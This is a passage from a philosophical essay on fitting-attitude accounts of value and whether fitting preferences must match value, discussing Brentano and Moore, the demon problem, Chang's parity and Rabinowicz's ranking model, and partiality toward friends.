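If Erin came to prefer the takahe's survival, she might prefer it only very slightly, even if it were far more valuable. The three premises allow this because they concern only the order of her preferences. Suppose again that the opera has a value of 10, the dinner 8 and the laps of the car park 1. One person cares nearly as much about the dinner as about the opera. Another is passionate about opera and cares barely more about the dinner than about the laps. Both put the three evenings in the right order, so both people's preferences match value in the sense the isomorphism thesis requires, though the second person cares far too little about the dinner.

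We can't tell from Premise 1 whether the things compared are good. It is fitting to prefer a sprained ankle to a broken one, even though both are bad. Andersson and Green Werkmäster (2020), in *How Valuable Is It?*, argue that a fitting-attitude theory should also explain how good a thing is, and that its defenders have mostly neglected this.

The disagreement about how to do so goes back to 1903, when Moore reviewed Brentano's book on right and wrong. Brentano held that what is good is worthy of love, and that what is better is worthy of *more love*. Moore replied that what is better ought to be *more worthy* of love. For Brentano, then, a thing's value depends on how intensely it is fitting to favour it, while for Moore it depends on how fitting it is to favour it, which today's philosophers might explain by the strength of the reasons for favouring it.

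Moore's account has some trouble with the strength of reasons. Global warming may help wine growers in northern Europe, which is some reason to favour it, but it may also kill millions of people, which is a reason against. If each reason separately fixed how valuable global warming is, it would be both good and bad, and so better than itself. The reasons therefore have to be weighed together, and a thing's value would depend on how far the balance favours it. Andersson and Green Werkmäster find this coherent but think Brentano was closer to the truth. Everyone in this tradition already explains the difference between good and bad by the attitude, since it is fitting to favour good things and disfavour bad ones. It would be natural to explain the difference between good and very good in the same way.

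They also show that Moore's account fits badly with premise 1. Suppose there is an overwhelming case for admiring one scientist a little, and a barely sufficient case for admiring another a great deal. If how admirable someone is depends on how fitting it is to admire them, the first scientist is more admirable, and it should be fitting to prefer her in that respect. But to prefer her in that respect is to admire her more, and she merits less admiration than the second. Brentano's account avoids this problem, because if it is fitting to favour one thing more intensely than another, it is fitting to prefer the first.

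Moore's idea still seems partly right. Andersson and Green Werkmäster suggest that the balance of reasons determines how resilient a thing's value is. If the reasons for favouring something far outweigh the reasons against, a lot would have to change before it stopped being valuable. So two things can be equally valuable even if one would lose its value much more easily.

On Brentano's account, a person who values all the right things can still value them too much or too little. Achs and Na'aman, in *The Subtleties of Fit*, describe Holly, who finds that a colleague has come to work in exactly the same clothes. Holly is so surprised that she falls off her chair and takes several minutes to recover. Some surprise was fitting, but not this much. There may also be things so valuable that nobody could feel strongly enough about them, as some people would say of God. Andersson and Green Werkmäster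 reply that it might always be fitting to love God more than one does, which would not require anyone to feel infinite love.

Matching the order of value comes closer to matching its degree if we also compare gambles. Suppose a ticket gives an even chance of the opera or the laps. If gambles are better or worse according to their expected value, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, which is less than the dinner's 8, so the dinner is better. Now suppose the opera lover's utilities for the opera, the dinner and the laps are 10, 2 and 1, and he chooses by expected utility. The ticket is worth 5.5 to him and the dinner only 2, so he prefers the ticket. He ranks the three evenings correctly, but not the ticket and the dinner. For his preferences to match value over every such gamble, his utility function would have to be a positive affine transformation of value, so the gaps between his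 utilities would have the same relative sizes as the gaps in value. This still wouldn't fix how strongly he feels, since a placid person and an excitable one could both match value over every gamble.

### The demon and useful preferences

According to premise 1, if it is fitting to prefer one thing to another, the first is better. Oddie has a version of the demon and cup of mud example that is about preferences. His demon will bring about the worst possible outcome unless you prefer that outcome to all others, in which case he will spare the world. It seems that you ought to prefer that outcome, even though it is still the worst.

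If "fitting" meant "what one ought to feel", premise 1 would be false. The isomorphism thesis would be false too, because the demon could make different demands of different people. He might threaten Ann unless she prefers the laps to the opera, and threaten Ben unless he prefers the opera to the laps. Each ought to do as the demon asks, so they ought to have opposite preferences. A demon could also keep fitting preferences from matching value by threatening to kill anyone who values something good.

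Some philosophers deny that such threats are reasons to value anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Derek Parfit, John Skorupski and Jonathan Way among them. They think the threat gives you a reason only to *want* to value the mud, or to make yourself value it if you can. A theorist who explains value by reasons therefore need not conclude that the mud is valuable.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because the threat seems to count in favour of valuing the mud. The sceptics need to explain why it doesn't. A popular explanation is that a fact can be a reason for an attitude only if you could have the attitude for that reason. You can't come to value mud because a demon will kill you if you don't, so the threat is not a reason for valuing it.

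But this condition rules out too much. In Mark Schroeder's example, Nate loves surprise parties but hates them if he knows about them in advance. There is one for him next door. It would be good for him to go, so a theorist who explains value by reasons should say that he has a reason to want to go. Yet Nate can't want to go for that reason, because learning of the party would spoil the surprise. The sceptics may be right about the demon, but a theorist who explains value by reasons can't use their usual explanation.

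Others accept that the threat is a reason and try to separate it from the reasons that bear on value. An early suggestion was that reasons of the right kind are facts about the object, while reasons of the wrong kind are facts about the attitude. This fails if the demon demands admiration for himself. His threat to kill you unless you admire him is a fact about him, but it doesn't make him admirable.

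McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, instead take fittingness as basic and use it to explain what reasons are. They need only say that a cup of mud doesn't merit being valued, whatever the demon does. They can still accept that his threat is a reason to value the mud, or even that you ought to value it. Hooker (2024) makes the same contrast between the benefits of having an attitude and its fittingness. It isn't fitting to admire a demon who threatens torture out of vanity, however useful admiring him might be.

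If admiring the demon would save the world, hardly anyone would care whether the admiration was fitting. A defender can accept this without conceding that fittingness is trivial. The blog post *fittingness and normativity* (2014) points out that it is fitting to care about saving the world, and to care about it more than, for example, having true beliefs. We can apply premise 1 to the demon's offer in the same way. An outcome where you have a mistaken preference and the world is safe is better than one where your preferences are exactly right and the worst happens. It is therefore fitting to prefer the safe outcome, but it doesn't follow that the worst outcome is any good.

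I think this is the best available reply for defending premise 1 alone, though it is less satisfying if we also hoped to learn what value is.

Some philosophers say that they don't understand what fittingness is, and Achs and Na'aman observe that people usually introduce it with examples such as admiration for the admirable. If we can understand fittingness only through such examples, premise 1 won't explain value to anyone who doesn't already understand value. But the argument for the isomorphism thesis needs only the correlation between betterness and fitting preference, so this objection doesn't undermine it.

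Preferences can be useful but unfitting in ordinary life too, without a demon. People who constantly pursue their own happiness may be less likely to find it, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this may be a good reason not to desire happiness, but it doesn't show that happiness isn't desirable.

Suppose that happiness is the only good. A woman who thinks about her own happiness all day has 5 units of happiness. If she cared more about her garden than about being happy, she would have 8. The second life is better, and it is fitting for her to prefer it. But in that life she would have an unfitting preference for a good crop of beans over her own happiness. So her fitting preferences give her a reason to acquire an unfitting one. The isomorphism thesis concerns which preferences are fitting, and it doesn't imply that people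 always do best by having them.

The man with the Fitbit might likewise walk more if he came to care about his step count for its own sake. This would be unfitting, but it could be useful as long as he still went to the opera. Which preferences are useful also depends on temperament. Erin may do more for wildlife by loving the Wetlands too much than by calculating where her money would do the most good. A defender of the thesis can use this to explain why we are reluctant to criticise her. But it doesn't fully answer Oddie, who thinks her preference is fitting and not merely useful.

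### Goods that nobody can value

Premise 1 also implies that whenever one thing is better than another, it is fitting to prefer it. In *No good fit*, Bykvist (2009) argues that some states of affairs are good although it is impossible or irrational to favour them. In his best-known example, there are happy egrets but no past, present or future agents. The egrets' happiness seems good, but nobody could deliberately bring this state about, because anyone who did would be an agent.

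Taking pleasure in the state of affairs is no easier, because it requires believing that the state of affairs obtains. Someone who is pleased that it is raining believes that it is raining. In a variant of the example, there are happy egrets but no past, present or future believers. Nobody could be pleased that this was so, because believing it would make it false.

Bykvist rejects the reply that only the egrets' happiness is good and that the absence of agents is irrelevant. We can take pleasure in happy egrets, but Bykvist argues that we also evaluate lives, outcomes and whole worlds, which owe their value to the good things in them. If only the basic goods merited being favoured, a fitting-attitude theory would no longer apply to most of what we compare. Erin's problem, for instance, is about which outcome to prefer.

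Orsi offers a better reply in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*. We can imagine the egrets without believing that they exist, much as we respond to people in novels, and it is fitting to take pleasure in what we imagine. The egrets' world has no agents, but someone who contemplates a state of affairs need not live in the same world. Orsi thinks that readers of the example already contemplate the egrets in this way when they judge the example to be good. The reply works equally well for preferences. We can compare a world of happy egrets with a world of suffering ones, both without agents, and it is fitting for all of us to prefer the first.

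Bykvist foresaw this reply and objected that the fitting strength of a feeling depends on one's distance from its object. It may be fitting to feel more distress at a recent tragedy that involved a few people than at the Punic Wars, though the wars were worse. It may also be fitting to feel more distress about a hundred people who died yesterday than about a hundred and one who merely might have. If the worse event always merited more distress, we would have to say that the recent tragedy was worse than the Punic Wars.

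Orsi proposes considering what it would be fitting to feel behind a veil of ignorance, without regard to who one is, what time it is or which world is actual. Bykvist had already rejected this idea, because anyone contemplating a world without contemplators must know that it isn't our own, and so can't be behind the veil. On a common view, any statement about what would be fitting in an impossible situation is trivially true. It would then be trivially true that favouring a world of suffering egrets without contemplators was fitting from behind the veil, and that world would count as good. Orsi answers that we can be behind the veil and still know that the egrets aren't real. We only have to treat such facts as irrelevant or, in his phrase, "do as if they didn't count".

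This reply protects the link between value and fitting attitudes, but it weakens the isomorphism thesis. Orsi allows that once we lift the veil, it may be fitting on balance to favour what is nearer to us. Then only the ranking that is fitting when we disregard our own position must match value. Someone who holds that all fitting preferences match value can't accept this and has to deal with distance in another way.

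Andrew Reisner has described goods that disappear when anyone values them. The birds of a lagoon, for example, might flourish only as long as nobody in their world values their flourishing. Their flourishing is good while nobody values it, but as soon as somebody does, the birds sicken and their condition becomes bad. Reisner thinks it can't be fitting for anyone in that world to value the birds' flourishing, because it would no longer merit being valued once they did.

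Orsi, Way and Rowland reply that it is still fitting for people in other worlds, such as ours, to value the birds' flourishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second proposal of Rowland's, that a thing is valuable if it would be fitting to value it were there anyone around to do so. This answers the egret case, since we can suppose that a few people turn up to watch them. It doesn't obviously help with the lagoon, where there are people already and their valuing the birds' flourishing would ruin it. Rowland therefore also rejects Reisner's assumption that a thing must still merit being valued after someone has begun to value it. This seems reasonable, because the lagoon merits being valued for how it is now, even if the fact that valuing it would make the birds sick is a very good reason not to value it. This looks like the demon's threat again, since the reason concerns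 the effects of the attitude.

*The fitting attitudes analysis of value* (Hurtig 2018) presents a harder case, set in the actual world. There is very probably some important truth that nobody will ever think about. Call it *p*, and let *S* be the state of affairs in which *p* is true and nobody in the actual world ever has any attitude towards *p*. *S* seems bad. But nobody in our world can regret *S*, because regretting it would involve an attitude towards *p*.

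Orsi replied to Bykvist that people in one world can respond to another. For this reply to work here, someone in a merely possible world would have to regret something about ours. She could imagine a world just like ours, but nothing connects her to this one in particular, so it is unclear how her regret could be about our world rather than some other world where the same thing happens. We can regret, in general, that there are important truths nobody ever thinks of. Hurtig accepts this, but holds that the particular state *S* is bad as well.

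One might deny that *S* is bad and say only that it would be good if someone thought about *p*. Hurtig's reply bears directly on premise 1. Let *S\** be a state in which someone thinks about *p*. If *S\** is better than *S*, it is fitting to prefer *S\** to *S*. But nobody in our world can have this preference, and nobody outside it can single out *S*.

The challenge assumes that an attitude can be fitting only if someone could have it. Hurtig finds this plausible because norms are supposed to guide us, and they can't guide us to do the impossible. A fitting-attitude theorist might reject the assumption. To say that something merits a response is to say something about the thing, and perhaps it could be true even if the response were impossible. But this answer weakens one of the advantages that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen claim for the theory in *The Strike of the Demon*, which is that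 it connects value with how we should respond, so there is no mystery about why values make demands on us. It is not clear what demand *S* makes if nobody could meet it. Hurtig says that defenders of the theory have to explain this, but doesn't claim to have refuted them.

### Ordinary comparisons

Even if Hurtig is right, this does little damage to the isomorphism thesis. The argument for the thesis applies to one pair of things at a time, so if premise 1 fails for *S* and *S\**, we can leave that pair out. The same reasoning still applies to every pair that two people can both think about, so they must still agree about operas, dinners and the habitats of birds.

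Achs and Na'aman raise a problem that bears more directly on the argument. They imagine Magnolia, who admires only what is admirable, regrets only what is regrettable and prefers only what is preferable. Her responses may still be unfitting. She might be proud of a prize that a stranger has won, an achievement that deserves pride but not from her. She might still be laughing heartily after a month at a joke that really was amusing, or still be afraid of an invasion that has already happened.

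Achs and Na'aman reject the possible reply that these responses are fitting but inappropriate for some other reason, such as being bad for Magnolia. They think a stranger's prize doesn't merit her pride, whether or not the pride does harm. They conclude that a thing's value implies that a certain type of response is fitting, but not who should have it, when, or in what way.

Most of these examples do little to undermine premise 1, because pride, fear and amusement are unlike preference. Pride is fitting only for people with some connection to an achievement, but anyone can fittingly prefer that the best candidate win a prize. Fear is fitting only towards what may still happen, but people can fittingly prefer, long after an invasion, that it had never taken place. And a preference can rank things in the right order even if, like Holly's surprise, it is much too strong.

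One of Achs and Na'aman's examples concerns preference. Iris and Basil are competing for a job. Basil is better qualified, so it is preferable that he get it, but Lily is a good friend of Iris. Achs and Na'aman think it would not be fitting for Lily to prefer that Basil be hired. Erin's case is similar. Nobody has threatened her or offered her anything for preferring the Wetlands, and she has no difficulty thinking about either habitat. If her preference is fitting, it must be because her attachment to the place affects what she should prefer, or because there is more than one acceptable way to rank the two habitats.

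## When more than one preference is permissible

The argument for the isomorphism thesis assumed that no more than one attitude to any pair of things is fitting (premise 3). A fitting-attitude theorist can reject this and say that some preferences are mistakes but several others may be equally acceptable. She then has to find pairs of things where people may fittingly prefer either one. Two equally good things don't seem to be such a pair, because the fitting response to them is presumably indifference. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two things may also be on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

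### Mozart and Michelangelo

Chang's example is a comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo as artists. It is hard to believe that either is better, so we may be tempted to conclude that they are equally good. Her small-improvement argument is supposed to show that they aren't. We imagine Mozart+, who is just like Mozart except that he lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem and a couple more operas. As Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, explains it, the argument has these steps:

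1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the better artist.
2. Mozart+ is a better artist than Mozart.
3. Mozart+ is not a better artist than Michelangelo.
4. If Mozart and Michelangelo were equally good, anyone better than Mozart would also be better than Michelangelo.
5. So Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally good.

Ronald de Sousa gave essentially the same argument in 1974, before Chang used it, and Broome and Parfit had versions too. But the argument doesn't show that the two artists are on a par, since they might be incomparable.

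To rule this out, Chang imagines a very poor sculptor, who is plainly a worse artist than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Suppose the sculptor improves by small steps, each in only one respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. It seems no single step could make him incomparable with Mozart. If so, Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

Rabinowicz doesn't find this convincing. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, but removing enough grains does. Likewise, it may become vague somewhere in the series whether the sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and by the end the two may definitely be incomparable.

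Vagueness could also undermine the small-improvement argument. Perhaps one artist is better, or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Mozart+ could then be definitely better than Mozart without being definitely better than Michelangelo. Chang argues that vagueness doesn't explain such cases, while Rabinowicz aims only to show that parity is possible. The dispute matters for the isomorphism thesis because, if there is a single order of value that is vague in places, two people with opposite preferences about Mozart and Michelangelo can't both be right, even if it is indeterminate who is wrong.

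### Required and permitted

In 2004 Joshua Gert suggested that we could understand parity by distinguishing preferences that are required from those that are only permitted. A preference is required when it is not permissible to lack it. Every required preference is permissible, but many permissible preferences are not required. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, simplifies Gert's proposal as follows:

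- *X* is better than *Y* exactly when we are required to prefer *X*.
- *X* and *Y* are equally good exactly when we are required to be indifferent between them.
- *X* and *Y* are on a par exactly when we may prefer *X* but may also prefer *Y* instead.

One person may prefer Mozart to Michelangelo and another Michelangelo to Mozart, even if they know the two artists equally well and judge them by the same standards, but nobody may have both preferences at once. The preferences have to concern Mozart and Michelangelo as artists, rather than as, for example, dinner companions. The requirements apply only to people who are familiar with what they are comparing, so someone who has never heard any Mozart makes no mistake by failing to prefer him to a worse composer.

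Gert's own definition of parity also required that if two things are on a par, the same preferences are permissible between each of them and any third thing. So if Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par and we must prefer Mozart+ to Mozart, we must also prefer Mozart+ to Michelangelo. Mozart+ would then be better than Michelangelo, which contradicts step 3 of the small-improvement argument. Rabinowicz therefore drops this condition.

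He also rejects Gert's formal model, in which each thing has a range of permissible strengths of preference. One thing is better than another if the weakest permissible preference for it is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the other. Suppose the range for one painting is 2 to 4 and the range for another is 1 to 3. Someone may prefer the first (4 against 1) or the second (3 against 2), so the paintings are on a par. If the second painting's range were 0 to 1, the first would be better.

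The model gives the wrong result when we add Michelangelo+, a slightly better Michelangelo. Each improved artist should be better than his original, but not better than the other original. Suppose the range for both Mozart and Michelangelo is 10 to 30. For Mozart+ to be better than Mozart, the range for Mozart+ must start above 30. But then Mozart+ is also better than Michelangelo, whose range ends at 30 too.

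Choosing different ranges doesn't help. If Mozart's range goes at least as high as Michelangelo's, Mozart+ must be better than both, and if Michelangelo's goes higher, Michelangelo+ must be. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang (2005) also argues that intervals can't represent parity. Gert later accepted that his model had serious formal problems and proposed an improved one.

It would be more natural to give Mozart+ a range only slightly higher than Mozart's, such as 11 to 31. But if people may combine any strengths within the ranges, someone could favour Mozart with strength 25 and Mozart+ with strength 15, and so prefer the worse artist. That combination should not be permissible, even though each strength is permissible by itself. Rabinowicz therefore thinks we need to consider a person's preferences together.

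### A set of permissible rankings

In Rabinowicz's model, *K* is the set of all permissible rankings of the things we are comparing. There is at least one ranking in *K*. Within each ranking, preference is transitive and never goes both ways, and if two things are level, anything above or below one of them is also above or below the other. He defines the relations of value like this:

- *X* is better than *Y* if and only if *X* is above *Y* in every ranking in *K*.
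- *X* and *Y* are equally good if and only if they are level in every ranking in *K*.
- *X* and *Y* are on a par if and only if *X* is above *Y* in one ranking in *K* and below it in another.

The order of betterness is the intersection of the permissible rankings, because it contains only the preferences that they all share.

Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations*, illustrates the model with trips to Australia and South Africa. He thinks parity can arise when each option is better in some respects and there are several equally justified ways of weighing those respects. Suppose that only beaches and wildlife matter, and we score each trip out of ten for both. Australia scores 8 for beaches and 4 for wildlife, and South Africa the reverse. A slightly improved version of each trip scores half a point more for both. Suppose also that just three weightings are permissible: 60 per cent for beaches,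 equal weights, and 60 per cent for wildlife.

| Trip | Beaches | Wildlife | Total, beaches 60% | Total, equal weights | Total, wildlife 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia+ | 8.5 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Australia | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| South Africa+ | 4.5 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| South Africa | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

These totals give the three rankings in *K*. If beaches get 60 per cent of the weight, the order from best to worst is Australia+, Australia, South Africa+, South Africa. With equal weights, the two improved trips tie for first and the two original trips tie below them. If wildlife gets 60 per cent, the order is South Africa+, South Africa, Australia+, Australia.

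Australia+ is above Australia in all three rankings, so it is better. South Africa+ is better than South Africa for the same reason. Each of the other four pairs has one Australian and one South African trip. The Australian trip ranks higher if beaches get 60 per cent and lower if wildlife does, so the two trips are on a par. No two trips are equally good, because no two tie in every ranking. If only equal weighting were permissible, Australia and South Africa would be equally good, and Australia+ would be better than both.

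Gert's ranges couldn't represent this pattern. In this model, betterness is also transitive because each permissible ranking is. If *X* is better than *Y* and *Y* is better than *Z*, then every permissible ranking places *X* above *Y* and *Y* above *Z*. Every one therefore places *X* above *Z*, which makes *X* better than *Z*. Parity is not transitive. Australia is on a par with South Africa, and South Africa is on a par with Australia+, but Australia+ is better than Australia.

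In Rabinowicz's model, Australia and South Africa are on a par, so it is false that Australia is better. If the three rankings were instead three ways of making a vague order of value precise, it would be neither true nor false that Australia is better.

A single ranking with gaps could place Australia+ above Australia and South Africa+ above South Africa, and leave the other four pairs unranked. This would give the same betterness relations as the three rankings above. But if it were the only permissible ranking, nobody would be permitted to prefer Australia to South Africa or the reverse, and the isomorphism thesis would still hold.

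Rabinowicz also allows gaps in the rankings in *K*. He calls two things incomparable if there is a gap between them in every permissible ranking, so that it is impermissible to prefer either one or to be indifferent. A person and a state of affairs are perhaps incomparable in this way, but it is harder to find two things of the same kind that are. He considers Sophie's choice, in which a mother must decide which of her children to save. Perhaps she must neither prefer one child nor be indifferent, but this may be a moral requirement that has nothing to do with how the children's values compare.

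There are four attitudes one can take to a pair of items: preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent, and having a gap. Any combination may be permissible, as long as at least one attitude is, so the model has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 basic relations of value. Two items are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. Parity covers four of the 15 relations, since indifference and a gap may each be permissible or not.

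Indifference between two things can be impermissible even when people may prefer either one. David Braddon-Mitchell gives the example of analytic and continental philosophy. It might be permissible to prefer either, but nobody who knows both could reasonably be indifferent between them.

### How far fitting preferences may differ

Suppose Ann gives beaches 60 per cent of the weight and Ben gives wildlife 60 per cent. They have opposite preferences about four of the six pairs of trips, but neither is making a mistake. So if the model is right and some things are on a par, the isomorphism thesis is false.

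One half of the thesis is still true. If one trip is better than another, everyone who responds fittingly prefers it. But someone can also fittingly prefer a trip that isn't better, as Ann does in preferring Australia to South Africa. Each permissible ranking extends the order of betterness, because it includes every required preference and may include others.

On this view, the theorist rejects premise 3 but keeps premise 2, since *K* is the same for everyone. Any preference permissible for Ann is also permissible for Ben. Premise 1 remains true as long as "fitting" means "required". So the theorist can say that value simpliciter is agent-neutral and still allow people to differ in their preferences.

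But they can't differ about everything. Suppose we improve the original Australian trip by one point for both beaches and wildlife. Its totals become 7.4, 7.0 and 6.6, while South Africa's remain 5.6, 6.0 and 6.4. Australia now comes first in every permissible ranking, so it is better, and Ben is no longer permitted to prefer South Africa. Likewise, if the survival of the takahe's habitat is better than the survival of the Wetlands, Erin's preference for the Wetlands isn't permissible, however much she loves them.

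The model also requires people to be indifferent between two exactly equal things, because they are level in every permissible ranking, but it allows people to prefer either of two things on a par. This requirement matters less for comparisons like Mozart and Michelangelo if Chang is right that very different things are rarely exactly equal. It matters more for similar things, such as the recovery of two children, where it would forbid the parent of one of them to prefer that child's recovery.

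Even when the model permits Erin's preference, her attachment isn't the reason. If the two habitats are on a par, she may prefer the Wetlands, but so may someone who has never seen an egret. Erin may also prefer the takahe's habitat. Her childhood among the egrets might explain why she has the preference she does, but on this model it doesn't affect which preferences are permissible for her.

Some philosophers would allow more freedom than this. According to the satisficing view, which Michael Slote defended, we may sometimes choose a worse option if it is good enough. If preferring something just means being disposed to choose it, this view contradicts the claim that we must prefer what is better. But if preferring is more than that, someone who books an adequate hotel, knowing there is a better one nearby at the same price, might not prefer the adequate one. She may just think it isn't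 worth changing the booking.

### Preferring without judging better

Rabinowicz credits Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud with an objection that also depends on what preferring involves. Rossi (2017) develops it in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*. Suppose Ann can't prefer Australia to South Africa without judging that Australia is better. If the two trips are on a par, her judgement is false, so it is hard to see how her preference could be permissible. If she also knows they are on a par and still prefers Australia, she has to believe both that Australia is better and that it isn't.

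Rabinowicz first interpreted a preference as a disposition to choose, which need not involve any judgement of value. But he then restricted this to dispositions to choose for reasons, because people sometimes have to choose before they have decided which option the reasons favour. If Ann chooses Australia because she thinks the reasons for it are stronger, the objection applies again.

He has also suggested that preferring is more like perceiving than judging. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, Australia could seem better to Ann even though she knows it isn't. This would explain how she avoids contradicting herself. But the stick's bent look is an illusion, and if Ann's preference is like an illusion, it seems odd to call it fitting.

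A better reply appeals to the weights. Ann can believe that the reasons for Australia are stronger if beaches get 60 per cent of the weight, and also that giving wildlife 60 per cent would be just as reasonable. Both beliefs are true, and neither implies that Australia is better without qualification.

In his 2011 paper, Rabinowicz preferred a more radical solution. He now treated a preference as two attitudes that differ in degree, and no longer as a single attitude to two things at once. Ann has one attitude to Australia and another to South Africa, and she prefers Australia if she favours it more, even if she never compares the two.

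Treating preference as favouring one thing more than another also allows for preferences between things nobody can choose between. People can admire Mozart more than Haydn, for example, even though they can't choose one rather than the other. It also explains why preference is transitive. If Ann favours *A* more than *B* and *B* more than *C*, she must favour *A* more than *C*. In the earlier version, betterness was transitive only because of a rule about rational preferences, which someone might reject.

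The new version still has to forbid some combinations of attitudes. It may be permissible to admire Mozart to degree 25, and permissible to admire Mozart+ to degree 15, but not to do both. If the two attitudes are really separate, it is puzzling that each is permissible but the combination isn't. A theorist can point out that Mozart+ wrote everything Mozart did and more, but this is a reason to admire Mozart+ more only when we compare the two.

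Rossi argues that three of Rabinowicz's responses to the objection fail. Rossi proposes that when two things are on a par, opposite preferences between them are only relatively permissible, not permissible simpliciter. To defend this, he distinguishes sufficient reasons for a preference, which are enough to justify it, from decisive reasons, which require it.

We might apply this to the trips by saying that Ann's preference is permissible relative to a weighting that favours beaches, and Ben's relative to one that favours wildlife. That would explain why neither Ann nor Ben needs to judge that one trip is simply better. But a defender of the isomorphism thesis could reply that neither preference is then fitting without qualification. To refute the thesis, one must therefore add that both weightings are acceptable, and that a preference which is fitting relative to an acceptable weighting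 is fitting without qualification.

Johan Gustafsson objects that Rabinowicz's account treats parity differently from the other value relations. Preference corresponds to betterness and indifference to equal goodness, so he thinks some attitude should correspond to parity. Chang also thinks we can take attitudes to a choice other than preference and indifference. If the only permissible response to two things on a par is to regard them as on a par, then everyone should respond in the same way, and the isomorphism thesis would be true after all, with one more attitude in the ranking.

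Gustafsson wants to avoid this result and allow several permissible preferences. Rossi (2015), in *Value and Preference Relations*, argues that Gustafsson must give up his principle that every value relation has a matching attitude to do this. Rossi sees no independent reason to accept the principle and thinks parity may be a value relation with no matching attitude.

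## Preferring a friend's rescue to a stranger's

Rabinowicz's model allows people to differ in their preferences, but it keeps premise 2, that what is fitting for one person is fitting for everyone. Friendship gives us a reason to doubt this premise.

### The rescue case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a friend and a stranger are both drowning and there is time to rescue only one. Call the friend Sarah and the stranger Steven, and suppose that Sarah's friend Sam is watching from the shore as a lifeboat sets out. Sarah and Steven are alike in every way that affects how good it would be to rescue them, such as their age and how many people would miss them, so the two rescues are equally good. Yet it seems fitting for Sam to prefer that the boat reach Sarah. It seems just as fitting for Steven's sister to prefer that it reach Steven, and for someone who knows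 neither to be indifferent.

Köglsperger (2026), in *Fitting Blame and the Partiality Problem*, presents this as a conflict between three claims:

1. Two things can be equally valuable.
2. Two things are equally valuable if and only if it is fitting for everyone to value them equally.
3. Because of personal relationships, it is sometimes fitting for someone to value equally valuable things unequally.

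Hardly anyone denies that two things can be equally valuable. So a fitting-attitude theorist has to say either that Sam's preference is unfitting after all, or that equal value doesn't call for equal attitudes from everyone.

Ewing discussed the problem in 1939, and Brand Blanshard raised it as an objection to his view in 1961. Blanshard pointed out that parents feel more aversion to their own child's suffering than to a stranger's, but don't usually mean that the stranger's suffering is less bad. Ewing gave two replies. In *Fitting Attitude Analyses of Value and the Partiality Challenge*, Olson (2009) considers one better than the other but neither entirely satisfactory.

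Parity doesn't help here, because Rabinowicz's model requires indifference between equally good things and so rules out Sam's preference. Suppose Steven would also keep his watch if the boat reached him. His rescue would then be very slightly better than Sarah's, and the model would require Sam to hope that Sarah drowns and Steven is saved.

Someone might insist that no two human lives are exactly equal in value, and that the two rescues are on a par. If so, preferring Steven's rescue would be just as fitting as preferring Sarah's, as with Erin and the two habitats. But if Sam hoped the boat would reach Steven, we would wonder whether he was really Sarah's friend.

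Sarah's rescue is probably better *for Sam*, but pointing this out doesn't help either, because he wants her rescued for her own sake. He would still want the boat to reach her if he were emigrating the next day and would never see her again.

Sam's partiality may also have limits. It might be fitting for him to prefer Sarah's rescue to the rescue of two strangers, but few people would say the same about a thousand. So even a defender of partiality can agree that value restricts what he may prefer. The dispute is about whether his friendship can make any difference to which preferences are fitting.

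### Reasons of friendship

Olson treats the problem as a special case of the demon and the cup of mud. Olson thinks that Sam's friendship, like the demon's threat, gives him a reason to prefer Sarah's rescue. On this view, Sam morally ought to prefer it, but the preference isn't fitting. If this is right, the rescue case is no counterexample to premise 2, and the isomorphism thesis survives.

But the two cases don't seem very similar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, almost nobody thinks the demon's threat makes the mud worth valuing, whereas Sam's friendship does seem to make Sarah's rescue worthy of his preference. The reasons also affect us differently. You would have to work on yourself, perhaps with drugs, to come to value the mud, whereas Sam wants the boat to reach Sarah as soon as he hears she is in the water.

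Köglsperger uses this second difference in a parallel argument about blame. Steve makes discriminatory remarks about Anne's husband. Anne also hears about a stranger who suffered the same wrong from somebody else. She judges the two wrongdoers equally blameworthy, but she is much angrier with Steve, and this seems fitting. It would be odd to explain her anger by its benefits, as if she blamed Steve for the good of her marriage. Part of being close to someone is being disposed to feel such things directly. Köglsperger doesn't claim that this refutes Olson's approach, but it does put the burden of proof on those who would treat cases of friendship like cases of threats.

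Olson's account of the moral "ought" creates a further difficulty. He holds that a person morally ought to have an attitude if and only if it would be fitting to disapprove of that person for lacking it. Köglsperger objects that Olson then has to call partial attitudes both fitting and unfitting. That doesn't seem to follow, because the disapproval is directed at Sam and the preference at the two rescues, and one can be fitting when the other isn't. But Olson's view still has the strange result that, if Sam were indifferent, it would be fitting to disapprove of him for responding exactly as the two rescues merit.

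Perhaps "preference" covers two different attitudes, and only one of them has to match value. Köglsperger solves the problem about blame by distinguishing indignation from resentment. Anyone who cares about people being treated decently responds to wrongdoing with indignation, and it is fitting for everyone to be equally indignant at the two wrongdoers. Resentment is personal and depends on how the wrong is related to oneself. Anne therefore resents Steve, even though he insulted someone else. So there are two kinds of blameworthiness, one the same for everyone and one relative to particular people.

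Drawing on Brentano, Takahashi (2026) proposed a similar division for preference in a July conference talk. Preferring can be a way of assessing which of two things is better, or a practical response in deciding what to do. Sam can assess the rescues as equally good, and it can still be fitting for him to choose Sarah's.

This would work well if Sam were steering the boat. But he is on the shore with nothing to decide, and he still hopes the boat will reach Sarah. He would hope so even if he read about the accident a day later and didn't yet know who had survived. Takahashi could widen the practical role to include hopes and fears, but then the role would no longer be specifically practical, and we would need another explanation of why these attitudes may be partial when assessments may not.

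### Betterness relative to an agent

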